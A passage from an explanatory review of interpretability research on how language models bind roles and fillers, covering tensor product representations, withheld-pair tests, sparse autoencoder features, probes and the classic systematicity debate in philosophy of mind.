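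Swapped edits mostly failed. The researchers ran eight such comparisons, covering two tasks, two sentence types and both directions of movement. Edits used on the right kind of sentence succeeded in 94–100% of cases. Of the 16 results for swapped edits, 12 showed success rates of 7% or lower, and the other four, all from sentences with relative clauses, ranged from 38% to 61%. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical position in these tasks, although some of its code may also depend on word order. These results could differ from the full-stop results because of the tokens examined, since the full stop is only one of many places where the model could record grammar.

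### What a successful fit leaves open

A program written by the researchers identifies "spy" as the subject of "helped", and the fitted formula only turns that result into a vector. GPT-OSS has to work out the subject from the words alone. McCoy and colleagues say that their method describes the structure of the finished vectors and doesn't explain how the network produces them, and they don't claim that the network calculates tensor products.

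Researchers have to supply the roles, which also limits where they can use the method. The arithmetic problems all combine three numbers with one addition and one multiplication, and the sentences come from small grammars with fixed vocabularies. Each task has its own role scheme and fitted formula. Ordinary text would need roles for jokes, digressions and unfinished sentences, and nobody has a complete list of such roles. Learned roles might help, as they did for SCAN, but that network encoded each command in a single vector and processed only a small artificial language.

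A copy can contain more information than the model uses. The researchers assumed the same roles in all 25 layers, although different layers probably encode different things. The copies can still work if each layer doesn't use the extra information. Success therefore shows that the proposed pairs are sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, but not that every layer encodes all of them.

Success also doesn't show which binding operation the network uses, because the formula covers a whole family of codes. The results so far also fit a list of role-specific features, since the edit above would work just as well if *polite as the subject's adjective* and *polite as the object's adjective* were two unrelated features. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested whether a fitted formula can predict the vectors for role–filler pairs withheld from the fitting data.

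## Are role–filler pairs composed, or stored as single features?

A network could represent cats as the chaser by combining a vector for cats with a vector for the chaser role. It could instead have a single vector for *cats as chaser*, unrelated to its vectors for *cats as chased* and *dogs as chaser*.

### Two descriptions of the same sum

A linearly transformed TPR is a constant plus one vector per pair. If *p*(cats, agent) stands for *W*(cats ⊗ agent), the code for "cats chase dogs" is

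*p*(cats, agent) + *p*(chase, verb) + *p*(dogs, patient) + *b*

Every such code satisfies the linear representation hypothesis, with role–filler pairs as the features.

The reverse is also true, because we can write any list of pair vectors, however irregular, as a TPR. If each filler and each role has a vector with a single 1 in its own position, the table for a pair has a 1 in one cell and 0 everywhere else, and *W* can assign any vector to each cell. McCoy and colleagues point out that a fit can end up like this whenever the filler vectors have at least as many numbers as there are fillers, and the role vectors at least as many as there are roles. With vectors that long, the two accounts allow exactly the same codes.

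The accounts come apart when the vectors are shorter. If each animal's vector has only two numbers, three animals can't all be linearly independent. Suppose that wolves = cats + dogs. Since the formula is linear in the filler, it follows that

*p*(wolves, agent) = *p*(cats, agent) + *p*(dogs, agent)

*p*(wolves, patient) = *p*(cats, patient) + *p*(dogs, patient)

A researcher who finds this pattern among the agent vectors can predict the vector for *wolves as patient* without seeing it. If the network stored every pair separately, the pattern among the agent vectors would not help predict the patient vectors.

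### Counting the vectors

McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that language models store pairs separately, because the models would need an independent vector for every combination of a word and a position. Their list experiment used 300 nouns, arranged in lists of three, four or five. Each role gave a noun's position from both ends, so there were 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 roles. Storing each pair separately would take 300 × 12 = 3,600 vectors, whereas composing the pairs would take 300 + 12 = 312 vectors and the shared map *W*.

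The map has a cost too. Suppose that activations have 4,000 numbers and role vectors have 12.

| Code | Numbers in the pair vectors or the map | Numbers in the noun and role vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 3,600 × 4,000 = 14.4 million | none |
| Composed, 50 numbers per noun | 4,000 × 50 × 12 = 2.4 million | about 15,000 |
| Composed, 300 numbers per noun | 4,000 × 300 × 12 = 14.4 million | about 90,000 |

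The composed code is about six times smaller with 50 numbers per noun, but no smaller with 300. The reduction factor is roughly the number of words divided by the length of a word's vector, so it grows with the vocabulary.

Large dictionaries weaken the counting argument. The biggest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, far more than 3,600 pairs would need. Even 20,000 words in 1,000 roles make only 20 million pairs, and a model could represent that many in superposition.

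However, researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, whereas a network has to learn each separate vector from examples, and many pairs, such as *cassowary as indirect object*, may be too rare for that. The architecture also somewhat favours composition, because an attention head applies the same matrix to every noun. Giving each pair an unrelated vector would require further non-linear steps.

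The number of features grows much faster when each one covers an ordered pair of entities. A single vector that describes two chases may need features like *cats as chaser of mice*, and 300 nouns give 90,000 of these for one verb. About 5,800 nouns would fill a dictionary of 34 million entries for one verb, as would about 580 nouns for a hundred verbs. With three entities, as in "*x* gives *y* to *z*", 300 nouns give 27 million combinations. A network can't have a separate feature for every possible event, but it can avoid needing to by keeping the entities on separate tokens. These counts therefore don't settle whether a smaller unit like *cats as agent* is composed.

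### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

The equations for wolves suggest an experiment, which McCoy and colleagues ran using DISCOVER again. DISCOVER fits a TPR to a network's vectors and then gives the network the resulting copies. This time they removed every example that contained certain role–filler pairs before fitting the TPR, then tested it on examples that did contain them. The network's own training data had included these pairs, so the experiment examines how the network organises its vectors. A good result doesn't mean that the network can handle combinations that were absent from its training.

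A decoder can sometimes find the right answer by elimination, so the researchers calculated how well it could do without any composition. Take a network that copies lists, and suppose that the fit never included A in first position, C in third or D in fourth. The test list is A M C D Q W. The fit did include M, Q and W in their positions, so the decoder can place them:

? M ? ? Q W

If the decoder can also identify A, C and D as the missing letters but has no information about where they go, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible arrangements. Only one is correct, so the decoder would be right 1/6 of the time, or about 17%.

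For *n* unseen pairs the baseline is 1/*n*!, which is 100% for one pair, 50% for two, about 4% for four and 0.8% for five. Examples with one unseen pair can't show composition, because elimination alone could solve them. The baseline favors the opposing account, since a decoder that had to guess three missing letters from the whole alphabet would be right once in 17,576 attempts instead of once in six.

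The researchers also had to stop the formula from fitting a separate vector to each pair. They added a penalty to the fit:

squared error + λ × (total size of the filler dimensions) + λ × (total size of the role dimensions)

The size of a dimension is the square root of the sum of its squared values across all fillers, or across all roles. Penalizing this size pushes the fit to leave dimensions unused. The researchers chose λ on one set of withheld pairs and kept another set for the final test. The table shows accuracy on the pairs they used to choose λ.

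| Vectors | Unseen pairs | No penalty | With penalty | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b, full stop | 5 | 0% | 90% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-3-27b, full stop | 5 | 0% | 86% | 0.8% |
| Bottleneck transformer, interleaving | 2 | 54% | 97% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 79% | 94% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 8% | 43% | 50% |

For the full stops, the formula fails completely without the penalty and succeeds with it. A penalty on the fitted formula can't make a network's vectors predictable if they are arbitrary, so it isn't forcing the desired result.

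McCoy and colleagues checked this with two encoders of known structure. One was an explicit TPR with random filler and role vectors. The other gave every role–filler pair its own random vector and summed them. They left both encoders untrained because training might have arranged the separate vectors in a regular way. Decoders learned to copy lists from either encoder with more than 99% accuracy.

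DISCOVER reproduced both encoders well when the fit included all pairs. When the fit left some pairs out, DISCOVER could still predict them for the TPR encoder, but it failed completely for the encoder with separate vectors. A good fit to pairs that were included, which is what most of the earlier results show, is therefore no evidence that a network composes them.

### Where the predictions held and failed

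In the final test on small networks, each list had six letters and between one and four unseen pairs. For eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, average accuracy was well above the baseline when several pairs were unseen, although some results varied widely between runs. The exception was the standard transformer trained to interleave lists. This is puzzling because the same kind of network had scored 100% on the lists used to choose λ, which contained two unseen pairs.

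The full-stop vectors of all seven language models passed. Some texts were lists of five nouns, and others were double sentences of the form "the spy helped the poet, and the baker helped the captain", in which both clauses used the same verb. The subjects of the two clauses counted as different roles, so one vector had to represent two events of the same kind separately. Accuracy was substantially above the baseline in every layer except the first, where some models scored at or below it. Perhaps little information from the earlier words has reached the full stop by that layer.

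The predictions held for GPT-OSS in five of the six tasks and failed in arithmetic. Edits to arithmetic problems had worked in about 98% of cases, so edits can succeed on vectors that fail this test.

The arithmetic problems may have offered too little data. They used only the 19 whole numbers from −9 to 9, and the fit left out six in each position, leaving 13 for estimating how position affects a number. For the lists of nouns, the fit used 280 out of 300. It is also possible that GPT-OSS does store units such as *3 as the first number*. With 19 numbers and three positions, there are only 57 such units, so storing them separately would take little capacity.

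McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks encode more than atomic concepts, which are concepts without internal parts. They allow that a network could use both atomic concepts and composed pairs.

A defender of the feature account could also reply that the network might have learned each pair vector separately, even though the experiment shows that the vectors follow a regular pattern. McCoy and colleagues describe how this could happen, using word2vec, a word-embedding model that looks up each word's vector in a table. Nothing in its design requires related words to have related vectors, so if analogies like king − man + woman ≈ queen hold, training must have produced the pattern. If the training text had never contained "queen", that word's vector would not have fit the pattern.

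This could also explain why networks that appear to have composed codes often fail on new combinations. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. On this reading, the pairs are learned features in a regular arrangement. The account must then describe the arrangement as well as the features, because the arrangement makes unseen pairs predictable.

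### Four interpretability tools from one formula

Zhang and McCoy asked how much of the usual evidence for linear features would follow if networks used TPRs. They fitted the TPR formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, with subject, verb and object as the roles. The formula accounted for 90–94% of the variance in three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. It accounted for 64–74% in the last-layer vector at the full stop in three language models. The researchers suggest that the second set of figures may be lower because these vectors weren't trained to represent whole sentences.

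They then used the fitted formula to derive four standard tools without training them:

- **Analogies.** Changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" adds *W*((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject), whatever the verb and object are.
- **Linear probes.** Let *W*⁺ be an approximate inverse of *W* that turns an activation *x* back into a table. The score for a noun *f* as the subject is then *f* · (*W*⁺(*x* − *b*) × *u*), where *u* is the unbinding vector for subjects. This is linear in *x*, as a probe has to be, and a probe for objects can use the same noun vectors with a different *u*.
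- **SAEs.** Each entry calculates this score for one pair, such as *actor as subject*, and outputs zero if the score is negative. There are 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 entries.
- **Activation patching.** In place of copying an activation from a run with a different subject, the researchers calculated the difference between the two activations with the formula for analogies.

The calculated analogies were at least as accurate as those from real sentences, in a test that allowed the input sentences as answers. The probes for EmbeddingGemma, whether trained or calculated, were right in at least 99.8% of cases. For ModernBERT, the calculated probe identified the subject in 90% of cases and the trained one in 99%.

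The researchers scored the SAEs by how often an entry was more active on a sentence that contained its pair than on one that didn't. Calculated SAEs scored 95–100% and ordinary trained ones 73–98%. The calculated SAEs had the advantage of starting with the right list of pairs, and trained SAEs that also had it scored 97–100%. The calculated SAEs also reconstructed the activations well, with an *R*² of 0.92 to 0.99. In patching, the effects of the calculated and copied activations correlated above 0.999 in all three language models.

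Finding a clean SAE feature for *actor as subject* doesn't show that the model stores the pair as a unit, since a code that composes *actor* with *subject* would produce the same feature. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that SAE features that can rebuild an activation aren't necessarily its basic semantic parts.

But 159 unrelated pair vectors would give the same results, since they too produce constant offsets and let linear probes read each pair. The fitted formula could represent such vectors because its filler vectors had 128 or 256 dimensions for 82 words, and its role vectors had four dimensions for three roles.

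Zhang and McCoy's evidence for composition comes from a smaller experiment with withheld pairs. In one part, small recurrent networks copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When the sequences contained at least one unseen pair, the networks gave the right output from 94% of the copies on average. The researchers did not compare this with a chance baseline. If they drew the sequences at random, nearly nine in ten would contain exactly one unseen pair, which could be solved by elimination.

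In the other part, they withheld seven nouns from the subject position and seven others from the object position. The average *R*² for the three embedding models was 0.95 on sentences with unseen pairs and 0.97 on other new sentences. This is better evidence because *R*² measures how closely the formula predicts the vectors themselves, without a decoder. If the formula had failed to predict a noun's contribution in its new role, *R*² would presumably have fallen much further.

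### Squares and pieces on a game board

In Othello, two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it any description of the board. A study the following year found that linear probes could detect whether each square was empty, held a piece of the player about to move, or held an opponent's piece. Three states for each of 64 squares make 192 directions, which could be 192 single features.

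Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions share parts. Their TPR probe has one vector for each square and one for each state. It uses a linear map to turn the activation into a table *B*, then scores every combination:

score(square, state) = square · (*B* × state)

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe was 99% accurate, the same as the separate probes, with only 57.5% as many parameters. A general method of compressing the 192 directions to the same size reached 85% accuracy, so the division into squares and states captured structure that the general method missed. But with 64 numbers per square, the probe can give each square its own dimension. It then just rewrites the 192 directions in another form, as a TPR with long enough vectors can do for any list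 of pairs.

Editing the model's activations gave no reason to prefer either description. When the researchers used either kind of probe to change the encoded state of one or more squares, the model's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board almost exactly.

They also replaced OthelloGPT's activations with an artificial code that gave each square–state pair its own random vector and added the vectors up. A TPR probe reached 99% accuracy on this code too, even though the code has no shared parts, so high accuracy here is not evidence of composition.

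The square vectors are more informative. For OthelloGPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in vector space were squares next to it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. For the artificial code, the figure was 24%, but only 3% when the researchers filled the boards at random, so some of this structure comes from the probe and from which positions occur in real games.

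OthelloGPT's directions for different squares are thus related in a way that 192 independent features would not be. But similar directions for neighbouring squares don't show that the model has a reusable part for "opponent's piece", and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it represents the board as a TPR. They withheld no role–filler pairs when fitting their probes. A more direct test would be to fit a probe without any boards that have an opponent's piece on, say, C3, and then see whether it can recognise one there.

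## What sparse autoencoders recover when a code is relational

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns a list of features even if the network binds items together. Wattenberg and Viégas worked out what this list might look like under several binding mechanisms. They call their arguments conjectural, and many concern idealised settings with random vectors, but the predictions can be checked in real models.

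### Echo features

One prediction is that an SAE will find echo features, which are several directions for the same concept. Suppose a network has *m* features with random directions *v*₁ to *v*ₘ. Each is independently active with probability 1/*m*, so on average one is active at a time. Let *x* and *y* be two sums of active features, and let the network store them as an ordered pair with a simple form of additive matrix binding:

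*z* = *x* + *Ay*

Written out in full, this is

*z* = *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*v*ₘ + *b*₁(*Av*₁) + … + *b*ₘ(*Av*ₘ)

where each *a* and *b* is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. If *A* is a random matrix, the directions *Av*ᵢ are probably almost perpendicular to the directions *v*ᵢ. The vector *z* then looks like a sparse sum of 2*m* unrelated features, and a good dictionary-learning method should find about 2*m* directions.

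If *x* describes the chaser and *y* the animal being chased, the dictionary contains *v*(cats) for cats chasing and *Av*(cats) for cats being chased. A code for lists of three items would produce three copies of each concept, and a code for trees could produce more.

The autoencoder's role-specific features, such as one for a cat chasing and another for a cat being chased, preserve who chases whom in a single event. But its dictionary doesn't show that the same matrix connects the two cat features, the two dog features and every other such pair. A researcher might label both cat features "cats" and dismiss one as a duplicate.

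Wattenberg and Viégas suggest searching real dictionaries for many redundant features that a single linear map can pair up. Such a map would also help researchers organise the dictionary. But in a 4,096-dimensional space, some matrix can map any 4,096 linearly independent directions to any other 4,096 directions. A convincing test would therefore estimate the matrix from some pairs and use it to predict others, as McCoy and colleagues did with withheld role–filler pairs.

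The derivation also assumes that the SAE learns the right directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that SAEs can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and don't overlap. Real sentences may not meet these conditions, since a sentence with an object usually has a subject too.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested SAEs on data with known features and found that the learned dictionary was the main weakness. A better method of choosing which entries are active couldn't make up for wrong directions. In a larger version of the test, another dictionary-learning method, DL-FISTA, also failed. Its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. An SAE may therefore fail to find an echo even when the network's code contains one.

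### Combinations and tags that a dictionary may miss

Outer-product binding could produce many more features. Suppose the network uses a linear map π to compress the outer product of *x* and *y* into a vector:

*r* = π(*xy*ᵀ) = sum over all *i*, *j* of *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ π(*v*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ)

Each combination of two features now has its own direction, so *m* features can have up to *m*² of these directions. With 1,000 features, that makes a million. If each feature is active in one example out of 1,000, a particular combination occurs in only one out of a million. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that an SAE might find "inspiring" and "architecture" but have too few examples of inspiring architecture to learn the combination. They use the term "dark matter" for representations that standard methods miss in this way.

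This problem mainly affects codes that bind two entities directly to each other, such as a cat to a mouse. Codes with a few general roles need far fewer pairs.

Some known features look like combinations of simpler concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that Bricken and colleagues found one feature for prepositions in scientific or statistical texts and another for prepositions in texts about poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions in general. If researchers could factor such features into their parts, they might recover the simpler concepts.

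But the size of the dictionary also affects whether a combination gets its own entry. In a 2024 project on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found groups of entries that work together. In one group, an entry was active on the word "of" in many phrases about quantity, while two others distinguished "some of" from "all of". When both were active, their relative strengths separated "many of" from "almost all of". Such groups were smaller and less common in SAEs with larger dictionaries. So the same network can appear more or less compositional depending on the SAE.

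*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether a noun's features stay active when an adjective is added. If a network adds the features for "yellow" to those for "shovel", the features active on "shovel" should stay active on "yellow shovel". The code *z* = *x* + *Ay*, with the noun as *x*, predicts the same.

When two features are present, an SAE can in principle activate roughly the same entries as it does for each feature alone. Sufficiently wide SAEs did this when trained on artificial activations made by adding known features.

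In real models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the noun's entries were much less stable. The researchers tested 200 sequences of phrases such as "This is a yellow shovel," with up to five adjectives before the noun. Typically 20–60% of the entries active on the noun alone became inactive, and the share rose with more adjectives. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost entries had been active earlier in the network, so the information had often been present before it disappeared from the SAE's output.

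Bolik and colleagues consider two common explanations insufficient. They judge interference between directions too weak to explain losses this large. They also consider feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one, insufficient because SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar losses. Outer-product binding would also predict changes, because "shovel" would contribute to different features when combined with "yellow". The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and adding an adjective also moves the noun to a later position, which could affect some entries.

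Binding IDs are hard for an SAE to recover for a different reason. An SAE can learn a direction only if it recurs across many texts, but an ID only has to match its partner and differ from the other IDs in the same text. In an extreme case, the network could give Alice and France a shared random tag that changes with every text. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that dictionary learning and ordinary probes might then find no useful signal.

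The IDs researchers have measured are more regular than this. They transfer between tasks and largely follow the order of mention, so an SAE might still find them.

### Why reading and steering may need different vectors

Echo features could also explain why the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with toxic language. Imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's vector *t*ᵢ:

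new *t*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + *At*ᵢ₋₁

If *v* is the direction for toxicity before this layer, then after the layer *v* marks a toxic current token and *Av* marks a toxic previous token. A probe trained on many tokens might learn *v* + *Av*. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, when that token is always harmless, might learn just *Av*. Both could predict toxic output well.

Now suppose that the toxicity of the next word depends on

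0.9 × (strength of *v*) + 0.1 × (strength of *Av*)

When both the current and the previous word are toxic, both strengths are 1 and the score is 1. Removing *Av*, the direction found by the last-token probe, reduces the score only to 0.9, while removing *v* reduces it to 0.1. The best intervention may remove a different amount of each direction, and researchers would have to find those amounts by experiment.

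Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best vectors for predicting differed from the best vectors for steering. Echo features could explain this difference, but so could a probe that relies on a correlation the model doesn't use. One way to investigate is to remove the suspected copies separately and then together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a general framework for such experiments. It keeps or removes subsets of SAE features while holding the rest of the activation fixed, and tests whether the effects of individual features predict their joint effect.

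### Features for a name in a role

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on activations from GPT-2 small in a task where the answer depends on the roles of two names. In a prompt such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small was right on all the original test prompts. The SAE had 1,024 entries and was trained on layer 9 activations at the final token of 2,000 prompts, which used 16 different names between them.

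For each name, the SAE had at least one entry that responded strongly when the name was the indirect object (average activation 30 to 52) and weakly when it was the subject (0 to 7). At the final token, however, the indirect object is also the next word, so an entry that seems to represent "Mary as the indirect object" may represent only "the answer is Mary". The analysis also doesn't show whether each entry has a partner that responds when the same name is the subject, as the echo hypothesis predicts.

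Munigety then removed individual entries and measured the difference between the logits for the right and wrong names, which was normally about 3.7. Removing an entry reduced this difference by 0.67 on average when that entry's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The entries therefore affect the output, but most of the difference remains when one is removed.

Removing 15 entries together reduced the average difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways. But if each entry matters only for its own name, most of the 15 are irrelevant to any particular prompt, so removing them gives little evidence about whether the model could do without all of its information about the name in that prompt.

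Among ten entries, those that distinguished the two roles more sharply tended to have smaller effects when removed, with a correlation of −0.56. The entry for Sid was 321 times as active for the indirect object as for the subject, but removing it changed the logit difference by only 0.34. For Jane, the ratio was 19 and the change was 1.16. With only ten entries, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. The estimates also vary between tests. In another comparison with the same basic wording, the change for Sid was 0.85.

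In that comparison, the wording changed to "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a drink to". The ten entries remained strongly active, but removing them had much less effect.

| Entry | Effect of removal, original wording | Effect of removal, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Adam | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sid | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Average of ten | 0.89 | 0.42 |

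The entries still perfectly separated prompts with their name as the indirect object from prompts without the name. The attention heads that matter most for the task had about the same effects as before. An entry can therefore still reliably indicate the answer after losing much of its influence on it. The information might have moved to another copy of the feature. But the SAE was trained only on the original wording, so its directions may instead fit the new sentences less well.

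The SAE also handled new names differently. For eight names missing from its training data, the most active entry was never one of the ten. One entry was most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. The dictionary thus had specific entries for names that often appeared in this role in its training data and broader ones for the rest.

### Training slots for relations

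Researchers can also train an SAE to represent relations they choose. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first trained an SAE in the usual way, then reserved one dictionary entry, or slot, for each of six relations, including *birth city*, *employer* and *university*. They trained the SAE further to activate the right slot and use it to predict the answer. They also penalised correlations between the slots and 10,000 ordinary entries, to keep information about the relation out of those entries.

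One test of this method used a version of GPT-2 trained to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. In layer 6, the most active slot matched the relation for every held-out question and for 91% of questions with unfamiliar phrasing. An SAE without the method's extra training spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of entries.

Adding a slot's direction could also change the model's answer. For example, adding the direction for *university* during a question about someone's date of birth made the model name the person's university instead. Such swaps gave the right new answer in 85% of cases according to the paper's detailed results, but 95% according to its abstract. At the same strength, three-quarters of the failed swaps still gave an answer of the right type, such as the wrong university.

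Without the penalty on correlations, the relation could still be read correctly from the slots for 69% of questions with unfamiliar phrasing, but swaps worked in only 5% of cases. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to leakage into the ordinary entries. This fits the idea that information stored in several places can be easy to read from one of them but hard to change by editing only that one.

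In a harder test with 20 relations, the model had to answer questions like "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" It first named the mentor and then the mentor's classmate. The slot for *mentor* was active at the first step and the slot for *classmate* at the second, with perfect accuracy. Swapping slots also worked better than using directions from a linear probe, even though the probe identified the relations almost perfectly.

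Each slot, like a function vector, identifies a relation but not the entities it relates. In the two-step task, the same slots would be active for "the mentor's classmate" and "the classmate's mentor", and the two would differ only in the order of the tokens on which those slots are active. Yang and colleagues note that the one-to-one match between slots and relations comes from their training objective and needn't reflect how GPT-2 itself organises relations.

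### Combinations that a probe can read

A probe may find relational information that the model does not represent as a separate feature. For active and passive sentences about cats and dogs, it can identify the chaser by combining word order with grammatical voice:

| Sentence | Cats come first | Passive | Cats are the chasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | yes | no | yes |
| Dogs chase cats | no | no | no |
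| Cats are chased by dogs | yes | yes | no |
| Dogs are chased by cats | no | yes | yes |

The last column is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two before it, meaning it is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". A linear probe normally can't calculate an XOR. If word order and voice each have their own direction and the network adds them, the four sentences form the corners of a rectangle, with the two "yes" cases at opposite corners. No straight line can separate these from the other two, so a linear probe can classify at most 75% of the sentences correctly.

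In 2024, Samuel Marks reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that probes could detect even XORs that seem to have no use. He took statements about the locations of cities, negated half of them with "not", and began each with "Alice:" or "Bob:". A linear probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. He found similar results for other arbitrary pairs of features.

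One commenter proposed that the model might not compute the XOR deliberately. It could write each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for instance because both rely on some of the same attention heads. Suppose that the first number in an activation represents "cats come first" and the second represents "passive", and that having both changes a third number slightly:

dogs chase cats = (0, 0, 0)

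cats chase dogs = (1, 0, 0)

dogs are chased by cats = (0, 1, 0)

cats are chased by dogs = (1, 1, −0.1)

A probe can now calculate

score = first number + second number + 20 × third number − 0.5

The score is 0.5 for both sentences in which cats do the chasing and −0.5 for the other two. The probe recovers the relation perfectly by amplifying a small side effect that the rest of the network may not use.

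Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Marks's data, "Alice" and "not" accounted for much more of the variation in the activations than their XOR did. An SAE trained to reconstruct activations with few entries would gain little from giving such a faint direction its own entry, so a probe could detect the XOR even if the SAE had no entry for it. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than the 75% baseline, so the signal depends on something the model learned. He considered several explanations and found none fully satisfying. Alternatively, the model may compute many combinations because some turn out to be useful. An XOR with "not", for example, could help it work out the effect of a negation.

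The finding also doesn't seem to hold for every model. One commenter combined "Alice" with the sentiment of product reviews in another model, and could read each feature with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. Another commenter found that probes on the small model Pythia-70m beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

Readable XORs could also mislead a probe for a simpler property. If all its training sentences are active, "cats come first" and "cats are the chasers" are always both true or both false, so the probe may learn a mixture of the two and could then fail on passive sentences. Marks saw a milder version with a probe for whether a statement is true, which worked equally well with "Alice" and "Bob" but transferred less well from ordinary statements to negated ones.

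A probe's ability to read a combination is therefore weak evidence that the model represents it. As with other probe results, an edit would be a stronger test, but the edit would have to leave word order and voice unchanged.

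## How far words, predicates and sentences are good models for vectors

Both the feature account and its rivals use terms from language to describe vectors. A feature direction works like a predicate, an entity's vector like a name, and an activation like a sentence. The comparison is inexact in places. A name need not carry any information about its bearer, but a linear map can often recover Miles Davis's instrument from his vector. A statement is normally either true or false, while the projection of an activation onto a feature direction can take any value. Whether such differences matter depends on what the comparison has to explain, which philosophers were debating long before transformers existed.

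### Systematic thought

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argue from the systematicity of thought, by which they mean that anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. If minds stored each thought as a separate unit without internal structure, some people should be able to think one and not the other, just as a tourist with a phrasebook may be able to ask for the bill but not ask who paid it. People don't seem to have such gaps in what they can think.

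Their explanation is that thoughts are built like sentences, in what philosophers call a language of thought. The thought that cats chase dogs contains a symbol for cats, and the thought that dogs chase cats contains the same symbol in a different position. Mental processes respond to the symbols and their arrangement. For example, a process that takes *P and Q* and returns *P* works for any two thoughts because it depends only on the form of the conjunction.

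This gave connectionists, who explain the mind in terms of neural networks, a dilemma that McLaughlin sets out in *Systematicity redux*. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of how the mind is organised. But if it explains systematicity by building a language of thought out of neurons, it isn't an alternative to the language of thought, just as a description of a computer's transistors doesn't compete with a description of the program it runs.

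Smolensky answered with the tensor product representation (TPR). Its vectors have constituents, so a network can treat *cats* the same way in both sentences. But he denied that such a network merely implements a symbol system. The network's operations act on individual numbers, each of which may mix several constituents, and a symbolic description captures the result only approximately.

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 with two objections. First, someone who writes "cats chase dogs" also writes "cats", but a network can compute the table [[1, 1], [1, −1]] without computing the vector (1, 0) for *cats*. They concluded that *cats* can't cause anything in such a network, because it isn't there. Second, they pointed out that a designer could build a network that represents "cats chase dogs" but can't represent "dogs chase cats". A TPR therefore allows systematic thought but doesn't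 explain why thought has to be systematic.

The debate continued without a clear winner. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already built many networks with structured representations, so the dispute couldn't mainly be about whether representations have structure. Several more models followed, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

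### Parts that are present and parts that can be recovered

The first objection assumes that a whole must physically contain its parts. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, van Gelder distinguishes two styles of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, which is essential to classical symbol systems, the whole contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality, which is typical of connectionist models, requires only reliable general procedures for building the whole from its parts and getting them back. For example, a compressed archive of three documents does not contain their text in readable form, but a program can restore all three.

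Whether the TPR physically contains its parts depends on the role vectors. If each role has its own column in the table, the vectors for both animals appear there. If the roles share columns, neither vector appears, although unbinding still recovers both. With compressed codes such as Plate's, the parts can be recovered only approximately, so functional compositionality comes in degrees.

These two layouts differ only in their coordinates, so anyone who holds that *cats* has causal powers in the first but not in the second has to explain why the choice of coordinates matters. It can matter where a network applies a non-linear function, such as a ReLU, to individual coordinates.

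A transformer seems to combine both styles. The word "cats" has its own vector at its own token, just as it has its own place on the page, while the vector at the full stop mixes information about all the words.

The editing experiments give another answer to the first objection. When McCoy and colleagues changed a word's role in GPT-OSS's vectors, the model usually answered as if the word had moved. Changing the constituent therefore changed the output, which is how experimenters normally test for causes. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the real causes are the individual numbers. But the real causes in a conventional computer are voltages, and programmers still say that a symbol caused a result.

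Later defenders of the language of thought have made the hypothesis less all-or-nothing. In 2023, Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum described it as a cluster of six properties that tend to occur together:

- discrete constituents
- independence of roles and fillers
- predicate–argument structure
- logical operators such as *not* and *or*
- availability for many kinds of inference
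- abstract content

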